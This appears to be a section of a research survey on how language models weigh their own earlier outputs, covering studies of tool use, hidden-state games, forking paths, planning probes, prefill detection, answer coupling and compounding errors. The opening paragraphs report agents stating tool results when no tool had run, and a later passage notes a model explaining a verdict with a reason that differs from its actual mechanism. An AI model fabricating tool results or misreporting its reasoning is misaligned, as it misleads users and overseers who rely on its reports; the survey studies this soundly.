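A recorded session still shows the results of someone else's commands. *ECHO* (2026) trains a model to predict the terminal's response to commands the model has just issued, while also using rewards to train its choice of commands. In Ortega's terms, the model learns P(o | do(a)), because its own choices produced the data. Two other methods, PaW and DGS-WM, do the same, according to *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026). These methods teach a model what its commands do, but they don't directly test whether it gives its own unsupported claims less weight than a tool's output.

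Models sometimes answer without waiting for the tool to run. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested thirteen models, most now well out of date, on simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools. Depending on the model, they reported a tool's result when no tool had run in 0% to 42.5% of sessions. In 462 of the commercial models' 469 sessions without a tool call, the model wrote a command and a final answer together, so it could only have guessed the result it gave.

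Many of these failures came from the surrounding software, which accepted the final answer without running the command. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of sessions with this software and in 93.5% with the model's standard tool-calling interface. The failures therefore don't measure how strongly the models believed what they had written.

In another experiment, Gurram changed one detail of a command after the model wrote it, for example from London to Manchester. The model received the result of the altered command and could have detected the mismatch. Wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In 157 of the 286 cases where a right answer became wrong, the model never repeated the command with the correct detail and continued as if the result came from its original command.

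### Telling the two apart

Other experiments give mixed evidence. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 models a record of earlier choices in a game with ten levers. The 2-billion-parameter model picked the most frequent earlier choice 96% of the time, even when that choice earned little reward, while the 27-billion-parameter model did so 14% of the time. On records with few repetitions, training the smaller model with rewards for good play cut its rate from 70% to 35%.

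This looks like the doubling in the lever example, but simple copying would produce it too. The earlier choices were also random, so the models weren't responding to their own draws. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) found that language models trained on such games can match Thompson sampling. They could do this by learning to track payouts, without generally distinguishing their own words from outside evidence.

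Models sometimes contradict what they have just written. *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI* (2026) reports that one model named the Oder as the river through Braunschweig and added, in the same sentence, that the Oder doesn't flow there. This is a single anecdote, but it shows that a model's other knowledge can outweigh its own claim.

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, built a method that can separate claims about the world from free choices. They train a model on pairs of independent expert answers to the same question, then compare its probability for an answer before and after it sees that another expert gave the same one:

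C = P(answer) / P(answer | another expert gave the same answer)

In the box game, a second expert always agrees with the first, so C is 0.5/1 = 0.5. For diners who choose fish or steak independently with equal probability, C is 0.5/0.5 = 1. If the model's probabilities for pairs are well calibrated, at most a fraction 1 − C of its answers will be ones that no expert would have given. This limit is one half for the box game and zero for the diners.

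Johnson and colleagues tested this method on a simulated frozen lake with one unsafe patch, which the experts could always see and the model could see only half the time. When the patch was hidden, the method rejected risky paths across the lake and chose a safe way around, although the training data contained no accidents. The method needs two independent answers to each question, which ordinary text rarely provides.

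None of these experiments directly compares a model's own claim with the same claim from an informed source. Researchers could use the box game to make that comparison. They could tell the model that an expert who knew the prize's location chose box 1, tell it that a blindfolded person chose box 1, or let it sample the choice itself. Before anyone opens the chosen box, the model should give a probability of 1 that the prize is inside in the first case and 1/2 in the other two. If it gives a probability near 1 after sampling its own choice, it is treating that choice as if the expert had made it.

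A matching test for plans would have the model sample a restaurant order and then ask it what the waiter will bring to its table. The model's own order should change this answer a lot, while an order from another table should change it very little. A model that passed only the earlier test might be ignoring its own words, and one that passed only this test might be treating all of them as true. The researchers would also need to read the probabilities in a single run, since a model that reasons first could work out in writing that it had only guessed. That result would still be useful, but it would show that the model can explain the distinction, not that its predictions reflect it.

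Asvin G. and Lindsey measured extra confidence in large assistants after their own text, but this doesn't settle whether the models treat their own words as evidence or as actions. The theory predicts the opposite for facts about the world, where an informed stranger's claim should reduce a model's uncertainty but its own guess should not.

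## Whether the choice is made before the words or by them

When a model writes "I will order the fish", the network may have chosen fish before producing the first word, or sampling the words may have determined the choice. If the network had already chosen, the feedback loop only carries out the choice, and a researcher could in principle find it inside the network without generating any text. Otherwise, a researcher who looked before sampling would find only probabilities.

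Suppose a user asks a model to think of a food and describe it, and 45 out of 50 replies are about pizza. The network may have had a plan, meaning that its internal activity already represented pizza at the end of the prompt and guided the words leading up to "pizza". Or pizza may be a strong default, which the network doesn't represent in advance but gives a probability of 0.9 whenever the text has to name a food. The other five replies suggest that random draws also affected the choice. If the 50 replies had covered thirty foods, the choice would have depended mostly on those draws.

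Counting replies can't distinguish a plan from a default. The only randomness is in sampling tokens, so if a network chooses a food before its first word, it chooses the same one every time it gets that prompt. A default would recur in the same way. To tell the two apart, researchers have to change the network's internal activity before the first word and check whether the words leading up to the food also change.

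### Objects, numbers and secret words

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* proposes a test. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, plays twenty questions, gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits all its earlier answers. The user then regenerates that reply. Shanahan and his co-authors expect the chatbot to name a different object some of the time, which couldn't happen if it had settled on one at the start. They give no measurements. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turns the game into a web application for students, and likens it to a version described by the physicist John Archibald Wheeler, in which the object emerges from the questions.

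If the chatbot names different objects, the final draw determined which one it named. If it names the same object every time, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may have planned its answer or had a strong default, or perhaps only one familiar object still fitted the answers.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, made the test quantitative. They told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, then asked about one number, such as "Is the number you're thinking of 7?". Each question came in its own conversation, and they repeated each one 200 times. For an honest player who has one number in mind, the probabilities of answering "Yes" must satisfy

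P("Yes" to 1) + P("Yes" to 2) + … + P("Yes" to 10) = 1

For 11 of the 17 models the sum was 0.05 or less, so these models almost always answered "No", whichever number they were asked about. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models were judging how likely a guess is to be right. Any one guess is right only a tenth of the time, so "No" is the safer answer to each question taken alone.

One version of GPT-4o gave answers that fit poorly with a number fixed inside the network, although their sum of 1.085 looks like a pass. The conversation before the question was always the same, so a fixed number should have received "Yes" almost every time and the others almost never. Instead, the model answered "Yes" to 7 in 60.5% of trials, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%. The sum also depended on the range. It was 2.18 for numbers from 1 to 3 and 0.08 for numbers from 1 to 20. At a temperature of 0.1,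 the model said "Yes" to 7 in 89.5% of trials, which is consistent with a strong default to 7, a number that people also tend to pick.

Two other tests in the same paper are less informative. In one, the researchers asked models to think of an object and answer up to 250 comparison questions, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 86.5% of games. It still contradicted itself in 72.5% when the researchers named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings. Most of the contradictions must therefore have a cause other than failing to keep an object in mind.

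The other test was a magic trick. The model privately picks four numbers, then follows instructions for rearranging and discarding them that guarantee the last number left will match one set aside earlier. Without written reasoning, the versions of GPT-4o that Huang and colleagues tested got a match in less than 3% of trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 always did. But R1's success doesn't show that it had any numbers in mind when it said it did, because it could have waited until the final question to pick them and work through the whole trick.

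*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) gives cleaner evidence from games in which four reasoning models chose a secret word and a simple program guessed letters. After four turns, the researchers split the conversation into branches. In one branch, they asked the model for its word. In the others, they asked whether it was a particular word, using five candidates that fitted the letters so far, including the word revealed in the first branch. A consistent model would confirm the revealed word and reject the other four.

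| Model | Consistent games, reasoning discarded after each turn | Consistent games, reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% |

The scores in the middle column are about what guessing would give. If a model said "yes" to each candidate independently with probability p, it would produce the right pattern with probability p(1 − p)⁴, which is at most about 0.08. A score of 12% is only six games out of 50, and guessing would average up to about four.

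The scores improved so much because the model could write its word in the reasoning, where the user couldn't see it, and the software then fed that reasoning back. Standard chat software discards reasoning between turns, so the word is lost. A short private note worked about as well, with scores of 98% for GPT-OSS 120B and 100% for Qwen3 235B when the model rewrote the note each turn. Commercial-style memory systems didn't help, because they store what the conversation already contains. In hangman, then, the feedback loop made the choice when the sampler drew a word, and the model kept to that word only while the loop kept it in the input.

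A medical version, in which the model played a patient with a hidden illness, gave more mixed results. Scores ranged from 2% to 26% without the reasoning and from 16% to 82% with it. The 26% is too high to come from independent guesses. A strong default could explain it if the symptoms pointed to one especially typical illness.

Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that no model restricted to the public conversation can play such games properly. Suppose the letters so far fit both "jazz" and "fuzz", and the player guesses J. The host must say yes if the word is "jazz" and no if it is "fuzz". But the conversation is the same in both cases, so the model's probabilities of answering yes or no are also the same, and it can't be guaranteed to reply correctly in both.

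The proof assumes that either word could be the secret. A host that always plays "jazz" would answer every question consistently without any private memory, and the player still couldn't deduce the word from the first few replies. The argument therefore rules out only secrets that differ between games with the same text. Without writing its secret down, a network could still hold one that the opening text determines, but the low scores suggest that these models seldom do.

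### Resampling at every token

Regenerating the last reply tests for a choice at only one point. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, developed a method that does it throughout an answer, which they call forking paths analysis:

1. The model writes one answer by greedy choice.
2. At each token of that answer, the researchers list the alternative tokens with a probability of at least 5%.
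3. For the original token and each alternative, they keep the text before it, insert the token, and have the model finish the answer 30 times.
4. A second model extracts the final answer from each continuation.
5. A statistical test looks for places where the distribution of final answers shifts suddenly.

The distribution at each position is

P(answer | text so far) = Σ P(w | text so far) × P(answer | text so far, w), summed over the likely next tokens w

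By the martingale argument, this distribution stays the same on average over the model's own next draws, although a particular draw can still change it a lot.

This happened with a question from HotpotQA, a test whose questions require several facts. The model had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972 and then use her name in a later step. For the first 33 tokens, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. At token 34 the model wrote "Mia", and nearly all the probability moved to Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967. If the sampler had drawn "Robin" at that point, most continuations would have ended differently. The model then invented a film role that made Mia Sara fit the question, treating its own guess as if an informed author had written it.

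In a physics question, the model wrote an equation that works out to 8.9 m/s² and then gave the result as 9.8. The first digit had a 54% probability of being 9 and a 29% probability of being 8, and the answer depended on that digit. The 9 was probably more likely because 9.8 is the familiar figure for gravity on Earth. Sometimes the answer depended on a less obvious token. In a word problem about electricity, the expected answer was $3,528 or $504 depending on whether the next token was an opening bracket or "by".

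The model was GPT-3.5, now long out of date, and there were only 30 questions per task because analysing one answer took about a million tokens. The share of answers with at least one sudden shift was zero for a simple coin-flipping puzzle, 7% for short stories, between 27% and 43% for mathematics and general knowledge, and 63% for a puzzle about joining the last letters of names. In most answers without a shift, the model gave one outcome a high probability from the start. That could reflect a plan or a default, and resampling can't show which.

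Bigelow and colleagues suggest that forks may mean the model decides what to say as it goes. They point out that a person who accidentally said "hole" instead of "hotel" wouldn't change the story to match, whereas a language model might. A fork shows that the draw determined the outcome, but it doesn't rule out earlier preparation by the network, whose internal activity could have represented both actresses before the sampler picked one.

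In a follow-up, *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a reasoning model. They analysed answers to 100 multiple-choice questions by Llama-3-8B and by a model of the same size trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's output. They drew 200 continuations for each likely alternative, at every token for Llama and at every sentence for the reasoning model. With that many samples, the curves were smooth except at a few sharp forks. Most of the smaller jumps seen with 20 or 30 samples were noise, which shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples, as expected from statistical theory.

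Most individual tokens now seem to have little effect on the answer, whereas the earlier paper concluded in 2024 that models are "often just a single token away" from saying something very different. The largest forks, where more than 20% of the probability moved from some answers to others in one step, appeared in 21 questions. However, both models were small, and the reasoning model's continuations ran to at most 1,536 tokens, far fewer than a current model might write on a hard problem.

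*Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) reports that in longer mathematical reasoning, on problems from a 2024 competition, 83% of forking points fell in the middle of a key step or just after one. But the method picks these points using the model's confidence, so they may be places where the model was unsure how to continue, even if every continuation would have led to the same answer.

### Reading the reply before it exists

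If a network plans its reply, some trace of the plan should exist before the first token. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) looked for such traces with probes, small classifiers trained to read a network's internal activity. Using only the activity at the end of the prompt, the probes predicted the length of the reply, the number of reasoning steps, which animal would appear in a story, which multiple-choice answer the model would give after explaining itself, whether an answer would be correct, and whether the model would take the factually right side on a claim.

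The probes beat chance on all six, in base models and assistants of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Within each model family, the probes did better on larger assistants. The models themselves were poor at the same task. When asked to estimate the length of their coming reply, base models gave estimates that barely correlated with the actual length, and most assistants did only slightly better.

Successful prediction doesn't require a plan, however. Dong and colleagues used greedy replies, so the prompt fully determined each reply, and any good summary of the prompt could help to predict it. If a story opens beside a pond, a frog is a likely character, and a probe that detected the pond could predict the frog even if the network had not yet represented any animal. The probes still worked on different collections of prompts, so quirks of one dataset are a less likely explanation, but associations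 like the one between ponds and frogs would also hold across datasets.

The researchers also applied the probes partway through the replies. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpret this as an early outline followed by more local writing. The drop could also mean that the network still held the information in a form that probes trained on the end of the prompt couldn't read. They acknowledge that they didn't test whether the activity they read affects the reply.

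### Rhymes

Rhyming verse allows that test, because the last word of a line has to fit a sound and the words before it have to lead there. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2025 study in which Anthropic researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku continue a couplet about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model wrote that his hunger was like a starving rabbit. The researchers found activity representing possible rhymes, including "rabbit", before the second line began. When they suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". The middle of the line changed as well as its end, so the network had been choosing the earlier words to lead to "rabbit".

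That study used a resource-intensive technique on a few examples from one closed model. Maar and colleagues used a simpler technique on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's internal activity over many first lines ending in one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and took the difference. They then added this difference to the activity at a single token near the end of a new first line and let the model write the second line normally.

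After a line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers pushed it towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In all but two of the models, pushing produced the new rhyme about as often as the model rhymed correctly without interference. Those two were small base models that rhymed badly anyway.

The new ending could have been a late change attached to an unrelated line. To test this, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply the last word again. Without the first line, the model had nothing to rhyme with, but it still restored the intended rhyme more often than chance, and about equally often for ordinary and altered lines. The earlier words in the second line had therefore been leading towards the rhyme.

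They found the same effect in answers to questions. When they pushed a model from an answer such as "eye" towards "heart", it wrote "an" less often and "a" more often before the noun. This points to a plan rather than a default, because the push should not have changed the article to suit the new noun if the model had not represented that noun before writing it.

The plan can guide later words without being written down because later steps can still use the network's internal activity for earlier tokens. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads, components that copy information between positions in the text, attended to the end of the first line. In four couplets, copying the altered activity of those two heads into an otherwise normal run reproduced 59% to 93% of the push's effect on word choice.

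These plans extend over only a few words, and the first line largely determines the rhyme. Even when a network has planned the sound, the choice between words such as "rabbit" and "habit" may still depend on random sampling. Planning was stronger in larger models and in assistants, but base models also planned, so planning can't depend entirely on the adaptation to a model's own text that the third view attributes to post-training.

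### Topics and prefills

A reply's topic is a larger choice than a rhyme, and an open request leaves it almost entirely to the model. Asvin G. and Lindsey wrote eight requests to think of something, such as a food, a sport, a philosopher or an invention, and explain why it was interesting. They sampled 50 replies to each from an assistant and from its base model. For all eight requests, the assistant's replies covered fewer topics than the base model's, and more of them shared the most common topic.

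They take this as evidence that the assistant commits to a topic before it writes. But the counts fit a strong default topic equally well, for the reason given with the 45 replies about pizza. The counts do rule out the assistant choosing evenly among many topics, and they show that post-training made the choice depend less on sampling.

In the prefill experiment, Asvin G. and Lindsey began the reply with a prefill such as "Haggis is", after either a request for that topic or the open request, and measured the entropy of the next few hundred tokens. In all eight domains, the assistant's entropy was higher after the open request. The base model showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because naming a topic narrowed an otherwise open reply.

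If the assistant had planned to write about another food, the prefill would have disrupted that plan, which would explain the result. But the prefill is also an odd way to start answering the open request, since the model would more naturally announce its choice first. A useful control would keep the same abrupt wording but name the food the model usually picks. If the model's uncertainty still rose, the cause would be the wording rather than a disrupted plan.

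Llama-3.1-70B could also say whether someone had prefilled its answer. The researchers told it there was a 50% chance of this, had it answer the request, and asked it to analyse its answer and give a verdict. In five domains where it reliably noticed short prefills, it gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. They then replaced the stored internal activity for the words of the open request with that from the matching specific request, such as the one to describe haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 in four domains and to 0.16 in the fifth.

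The swap also worked in reverse. When the model answered an open request freely, it correctly reported that nobody had prefilled the answer. When the researchers replaced the activity from that request with activity from a specific request, the model wrongly reported a prefill. This happened in all eight domains, at one or more of the points where they tried the swap. The swap could change the verdict even after the model had finished its answer, just before it began the analysis. So the model compares the answer with the stored activity for the request when it needs a verdict, rather than detecting a prefill when it happens and storing the result. This comparison seems to be separate from the lower entropy on a model's own text, because the part of the swap that carried information about surprise and entropy didn't affect the verdict.

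The model gives a different reason in its written analysis. In one transcript, it correctly identified an answer about the colour blue as prefilled and explained that the opening sentence was more poetic than its usual tone. It didn't mention having had another colour in mind.

Asvin G. and Lindsey describe the stored activity as the model's intent. Most of the swap results have a simpler explanation. The activity from "Describe haggis" carries the information that the user asked about haggis, so an answer about haggis fits and one about pizza doesn't, whether or not the model planned a topic. This doesn't explain the verdicts before any swap, because haggis is an acceptable answer to a request for any food and the model still flagged it as a likely prefill. In that case it must have detected either the unusual opening or a mismatch with the food it would have chosen.

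Swapping the model's activity between two open requests would help show whether it chooses before it writes. Suppose neither request mentions a food, but one usually leads the model to write about pizza and the other about sushi. The model writes freely about pizza, and researchers then swap in the activity from the request that usually leads to sushi. If the model then says its reply was prefilled, the stored activity must contain something about the food it was inclined to choose. If the same swap before the first word turned the reply to sushi, this would show that the activity also affects what the model writes. Researchers would still need to check the words before "sushi", as Maar and colleagues did with rhymes, to tell a plan from a default.

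## How strongly earlier answers shape later ones

Once the model outputs the word "pizza", the word stays in its input, whether a plan or a random draw produced it. The word's effect on later answers is easier to measure than its origin, because researchers can change the word and compare the answers that follow.

### Changing one earlier answer

Armstrong did this with 22 open-weight models of 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. The study used 120 entities, ranging from chess and tomatoes to penguins and politicians, and six yes-or-no questions about each. Pairing the questions in both orders gave 3,600 pairs. In each conversation, the user asks one question, the assistant's turn answers it in a single word, and the user asks the other. Armstrong fixed the first answer to "Yes" or "No" and measured the change in the log-odds of "Yes" on the second question:

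coupling = log-odds(second "Yes" | first answer "Yes") − log-odds(second "Yes" | first answer "No")

Suppose the log-odds of a second "Yes" are 1.5 after a first "Yes" and 0.5 after a first "No". The coupling is then 1, and the probability of a second "Yes" is 0.82 after "Yes" and 0.62 after "No". The two conversations differ in only one token, so that token must have caused the difference.

In 21 of the 22 models, changing the first answer moved the probability of a "Yes" to the second question by 6 to 22 percentage points on average. In the other, Qwen3-0.6B, the average was 71 points. These averages include many cases where the effect on the reply was negligible. When asked the second question alone, the assistants gave their answer a probability of at least 0.99 on about two-thirds of the pairs, and even a shift of 2 in the log-odds lowers 0.99 only to 0.93.

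In 15 of the 19 assistants, most couplings were negative, so a first "Yes" made a second "Yes" less likely. The meaning of the questions may explain some of these, since someone who calls a tomato a fruit is less likely to call it a vegetable. But it can't fully explain them, because the same questions gave mostly positive couplings in all three base models. When Armstrong changed only the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of the conversation, the share of positive couplings in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 rose from 12% to 81%. A coupling therefore measures influence, which can make a model's answers more or less consistent.

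### The commitment direction

At every token, each layer of a network represents its current state as a long list of numbers. Armstrong recorded this list at the first answer, once for "Yes" and once for "No", and subtracted one from the other:

d = h("Yes") − h("No")

The result is the question's commitment direction. Two questions with more similar directions tended to have a more positive coupling. On entities that Armstrong had set aside for testing, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across models.

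Averaging over many questions gives one shared direction g for each model. To remove it, Armstrong replaced the state h at each token, across a band of layers, with

h − ((h · g) − m) g

Here h · g measures how far the state lies along g, and m is the average of h · g on ordinary text. After the replacement, every state has the same value along g, whichever answer came first. This left at most 17% of the coupling in any model, while removing a random direction from the assistants left at least 75%.

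This is good evidence that most of the effect passes through one direction, but the direction also carries something besides the first answer, because removing it changed some answers to questions asked alone. In the version of the procedure that least damaged the models' other abilities, 16 of the 19 assistants kept the same answer to at least 90% of these questions, but Qwen3-4B did so for 66% and Qwen3-1.7B for 60%. In those two models, the direction seems to include a general leaning towards "Yes" or "No".

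Armstrong inserted all the first answers, so a model often had to continue from one it would almost never have given. The main prompt also told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking an opinion survey. Some carry-over is therefore correct inference about that person, as it was about the authors in the tax example. A respondent who calls most politicians honest, for instance, probably also finds them trustworthy. Armstrong did not calculate how large a shift this would justify, so the couplings don't separate sound inference from any excess. The survey role didn't create the effect, because the similarity of the directions still predicted the coupling in six models that Armstrong also tested as ordinary assistants.

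### Showing or hiding a model's own answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues let the model choose its own first answer. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city, then asked again. The second prompt contained either the model's first answer or "xx" in its place. Some prompts also gave the opinion and supposed accuracy of another model, which the researchers had invented.

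On average, Gemma changed its first answer 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden from it and 13.1% when it was visible. With no advice, it never changed a visible answer. Contrary advice made it change 85% of hidden answers but 39% of visible ones.

Users want some of this stability. A model that gives one of two options a probability of 0.6 and samples independently each time will give conflicting answers 48% of the time when asked twice, and keeping the first answer in view can prevent that. But showing Gemma its answer also made it overconfident by 21 percentage points, although the answer added no information about the city. When the answer was hidden and Gemma received no advice, its confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly.

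The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the first answer to a different model of similar size. Gemma then changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones. On a factual question, another model's answer should influence Gemma more than its own, not less, because the other model might have information that Gemma lacks. Gemma may have been responding more to the statement that the answer was its own than to any sign of its own writing.

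When Gemma's first answer was hidden, contrary advice moved its confidence 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule would justify, so the model didn't resist contrary advice in general. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept visible answers more often than hidden ones, but all these models are much less capable than current ones.

### Wrong answers in the conversation

Consistency with an earlier answer does harm when that answer is wrong. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) asked models to solve problems after placing wrong answers either in the assistant's earlier turns or in the user's message, as a suggestion. They named the effect for the models' tendency to settle on whatever answer the conversation already contains.

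They tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on problems in programming and spatial reasoning. Wrong answers in the assistant's turns cut accuracy by 36% in programming and 37% in spatial reasoning. Wrong answers suggested by the user cut it by 45% and 39%. On controversial claims, such as whether employers should be allowed to track their staff, the assistant's turns had the larger effect. The models abandoned their usual position in 28% of replies when the opposite position appeared as their own earlier answer, and in 18% when the user supported the opposite position. Without either, they did so less than 5% of the time.

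These results don't show that text in the assistant's turn generally has more influence than text in the user's. The comparison is also uneven because, in the programming test, the assistant's mistake appeared in five earlier turns, while the user's suggestion appeared only once.

Nam and colleagues found that a single earlier mistake lowered three small open models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 10% to 42%, and five mistakes lowered it by 24% to 62%. They also tested hard science questions with four choices. After two turns containing a randomly chosen wrong option, 45% of Gemma 2 2B's errors repeated that option, and after ten turns, 98% did. Random guessing among the three wrong options would repeat it about a third of the time.

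These tests use unusual conversations in which the user keeps posing the same problem without comment and the assistant gives the same answer each time. Such a transcript is likely to continue with the same answer, even if that answer is a poor one.

The same narrowing occurred when the model had written the earlier text itself and the text contained no mistake. On one collection of real users' questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average of 49 different replies in 50 attempts. When Nam and colleagues picked one of its replies at random and placed it in five earlier turns, Gemini gave only eight.

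In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a problem together with one or two failed solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing a new one. Across eight tasks in mathematics, science, programming and puzzles, accuracy typically fell by 10% to 20% compared with solving the problem without the failed solutions. The stronger models lost less. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, one failed solution lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score from 51.9% to 18.8%, and GPT-5's from 87.5% to 81.7%.

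One of the puzzles was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Every attempt can be written as a tree of operations, so Cheng and colleagues could count the edits needed to turn one attempt into another. When the models saw a failed attempt, their new attempts were closer to it than the ones they made without seeing it. This was true even when the researchers stated in the prompt that the earlier attempt was wrong, and accuracy was usually still lower than when the models hadn't seen it.

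The failed solutions appeared in the user's turn and came from several strong open models, sometimes including the one being tested, so contextual drag doesn't require a feedback loop. But a loop can produce it. When Cheng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revise its own solutions, its accuracy gradually fell, whereas the accuracy of a majority vote among independent attempts rose with more attempts.

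### Mistakes in long tasks

In 2023, Muru Zhang and co-workers described how a model's hallucinations can "snowball", with one false claim leading to others. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether errors lead to more errors on a task so simple that almost any mistake would be a failure of execution. The model receives a dictionary that assigns each of many common words a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the user names a word, and the model adds its number to a running total.

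Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in the main test, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If the error rate were constant, it would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result.

To test whether mistakes caused further mistakes, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories for the assistant's turns and varied the share of wrong totals. They checked whether the model added the next number correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so that an inherited error didn't count as a new one. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start in the smaller models, but near perfect in models with more than 200 billion parameters. As the share of wrong totals rose, accuracy fell in the large models too. Sinha and colleagues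 call this "self-conditioning", using the term more narrowly than it has been used so far, to mean that past mistakes in the input make new ones more likely.

Self-conditioning in this sense can't explain a model's first mistake, because no mistake comes before it. The failures within 15 turns must begin with something else, such as the growing length of the input. Self-conditioning explains why the error rate keeps rising after the first mistake.

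Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer with a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent turns in the input. The window removes old mistakes but must still include the latest total, which the model needs for the next addition. Feeding back every turn supplies that total along with many earlier ones that are not needed and can mislead the model.

Sinha and colleagues also searched published records of failed runs by AI agents for signs of the same problem. They estimate that about 20% of failures look like this problem on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop), and 48% on ALFWorld (a simulated household). They acknowledge that judging individual steps in such records is subjective.

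### Do errors compound?

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the whole task, it completes t steps with probability

P(success) = pᵗ

If each step has an independent 1% chance of error, the chance of making no errors is 37% over 100 steps and 0.7% over 500. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, made a similar argument in a 2023 talk, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

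The same formula gives the task length H at which the model still succeeds with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of one half, H is about 69 steps at a 1% error rate and 693 at 0.1%. Halving a small error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete. An improvement that looks minor on a single-step test can therefore matter a great deal on long tasks, so Sinha and colleagues use the formula to reach nearly the opposite conclusion to LeCun's.

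Both arguments assume a constant error rate and no correction of mistakes. Self-conditioning breaks the first assumption and makes long tasks harder than the formula predicts, but they can be much easier if the model corrects its mistakes. If a model goes wrong at 1% of steps but repairs an existing error with probability 0.2 at each later step, it has about a 95% chance of being on track after 100 steps. With a repair probability of only 0.01, the chance is 57%, still well above the 37% for a model that never repairs errors. Correction helps only with mistakes that can be undone, such as a faulty line of code, and not with an email that the model has already sent.

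### Whether models correct themselves

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma would correct a wrong answer on a task it could do perfectly, picking the even number from a pair. They replaced its right answer with the wrong one and asked again. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, averaged over different kinds of advice. The question clearly still affected its answers, but Gemma also kept about a quarter of the wrong answers, which it would never have given on its own.

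Instructions to check earlier work have had mixed results. When Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their previous total at every turn, Gemma 3 models that wrote out their reasoning did better at first, but the checks filled up their input, and their performance collapsed sooner. Qwen3 models trained to reason barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

With reasoning turned on, however, those Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier totals were all correct or all wrong. Training with rewards may have made them aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern. The software also removed their reasoning from earlier turns, and their new reasoning didn't refer to their old answers, which may also explain the result. If so, they avoided self-conditioning partly because they didn't use their earlier answers.

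This seems to conflict with contextual drag, which affected reasoning models, including Qwen3. The tasks may explain the difference. In the adding task, a wrong total is only a number, and the next addition is easy. Cheng and colleagues gave the models a plausible but flawed solution to a hard problem and required them to work through it. Among replies that correctly rejected the flawed solution, GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than when it started fresh, while the Nemotron models recovered most or all of their accuracy and sometimes exceeded it.

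Training can help models recover from earlier errors, but it has drawbacks. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to start again whenever it judged a solution wrong. On a set of 2024 competition problems, its score after seeing a failed solution rose from 17.5% to 40.6%. Before this training, it scored 51.9% without seeing a failed solution. The training also made it worse at using correct solutions. Nam and colleagues trained small models on conversations containing artificial mistakes. The models then handled inserted errors much better, but didn't reliably get better at correcting their own errors over several attempts.

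Within a single reply, writing out steps helps far more than it hurts. Sinha and colleagues asked models to add up a list of numbers in one reply and recorded the longest list they could handle with at least 80% accuracy. Without written steps, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two of the largest open models at the time, couldn't manage more than six numbers. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. By the compounding formula, GPT-5's result implies about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. The researchers didn't measure how many errors it made and fixed.

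### Isolating the feedback loop

Most of these experiments show that earlier text affects later answers, but not whether it matters that the model wrote that text. Testing this requires four versions of the same conversation. The first keeps the model's answer in the assistant's turn, and the second hides it. The third replaces it with another model's answer that has the same content, to test whether the model's own wording has an effect. The fourth moves the model's answer to the user's turn, to test whether the effect depends on labelling the answer as the assistant's.

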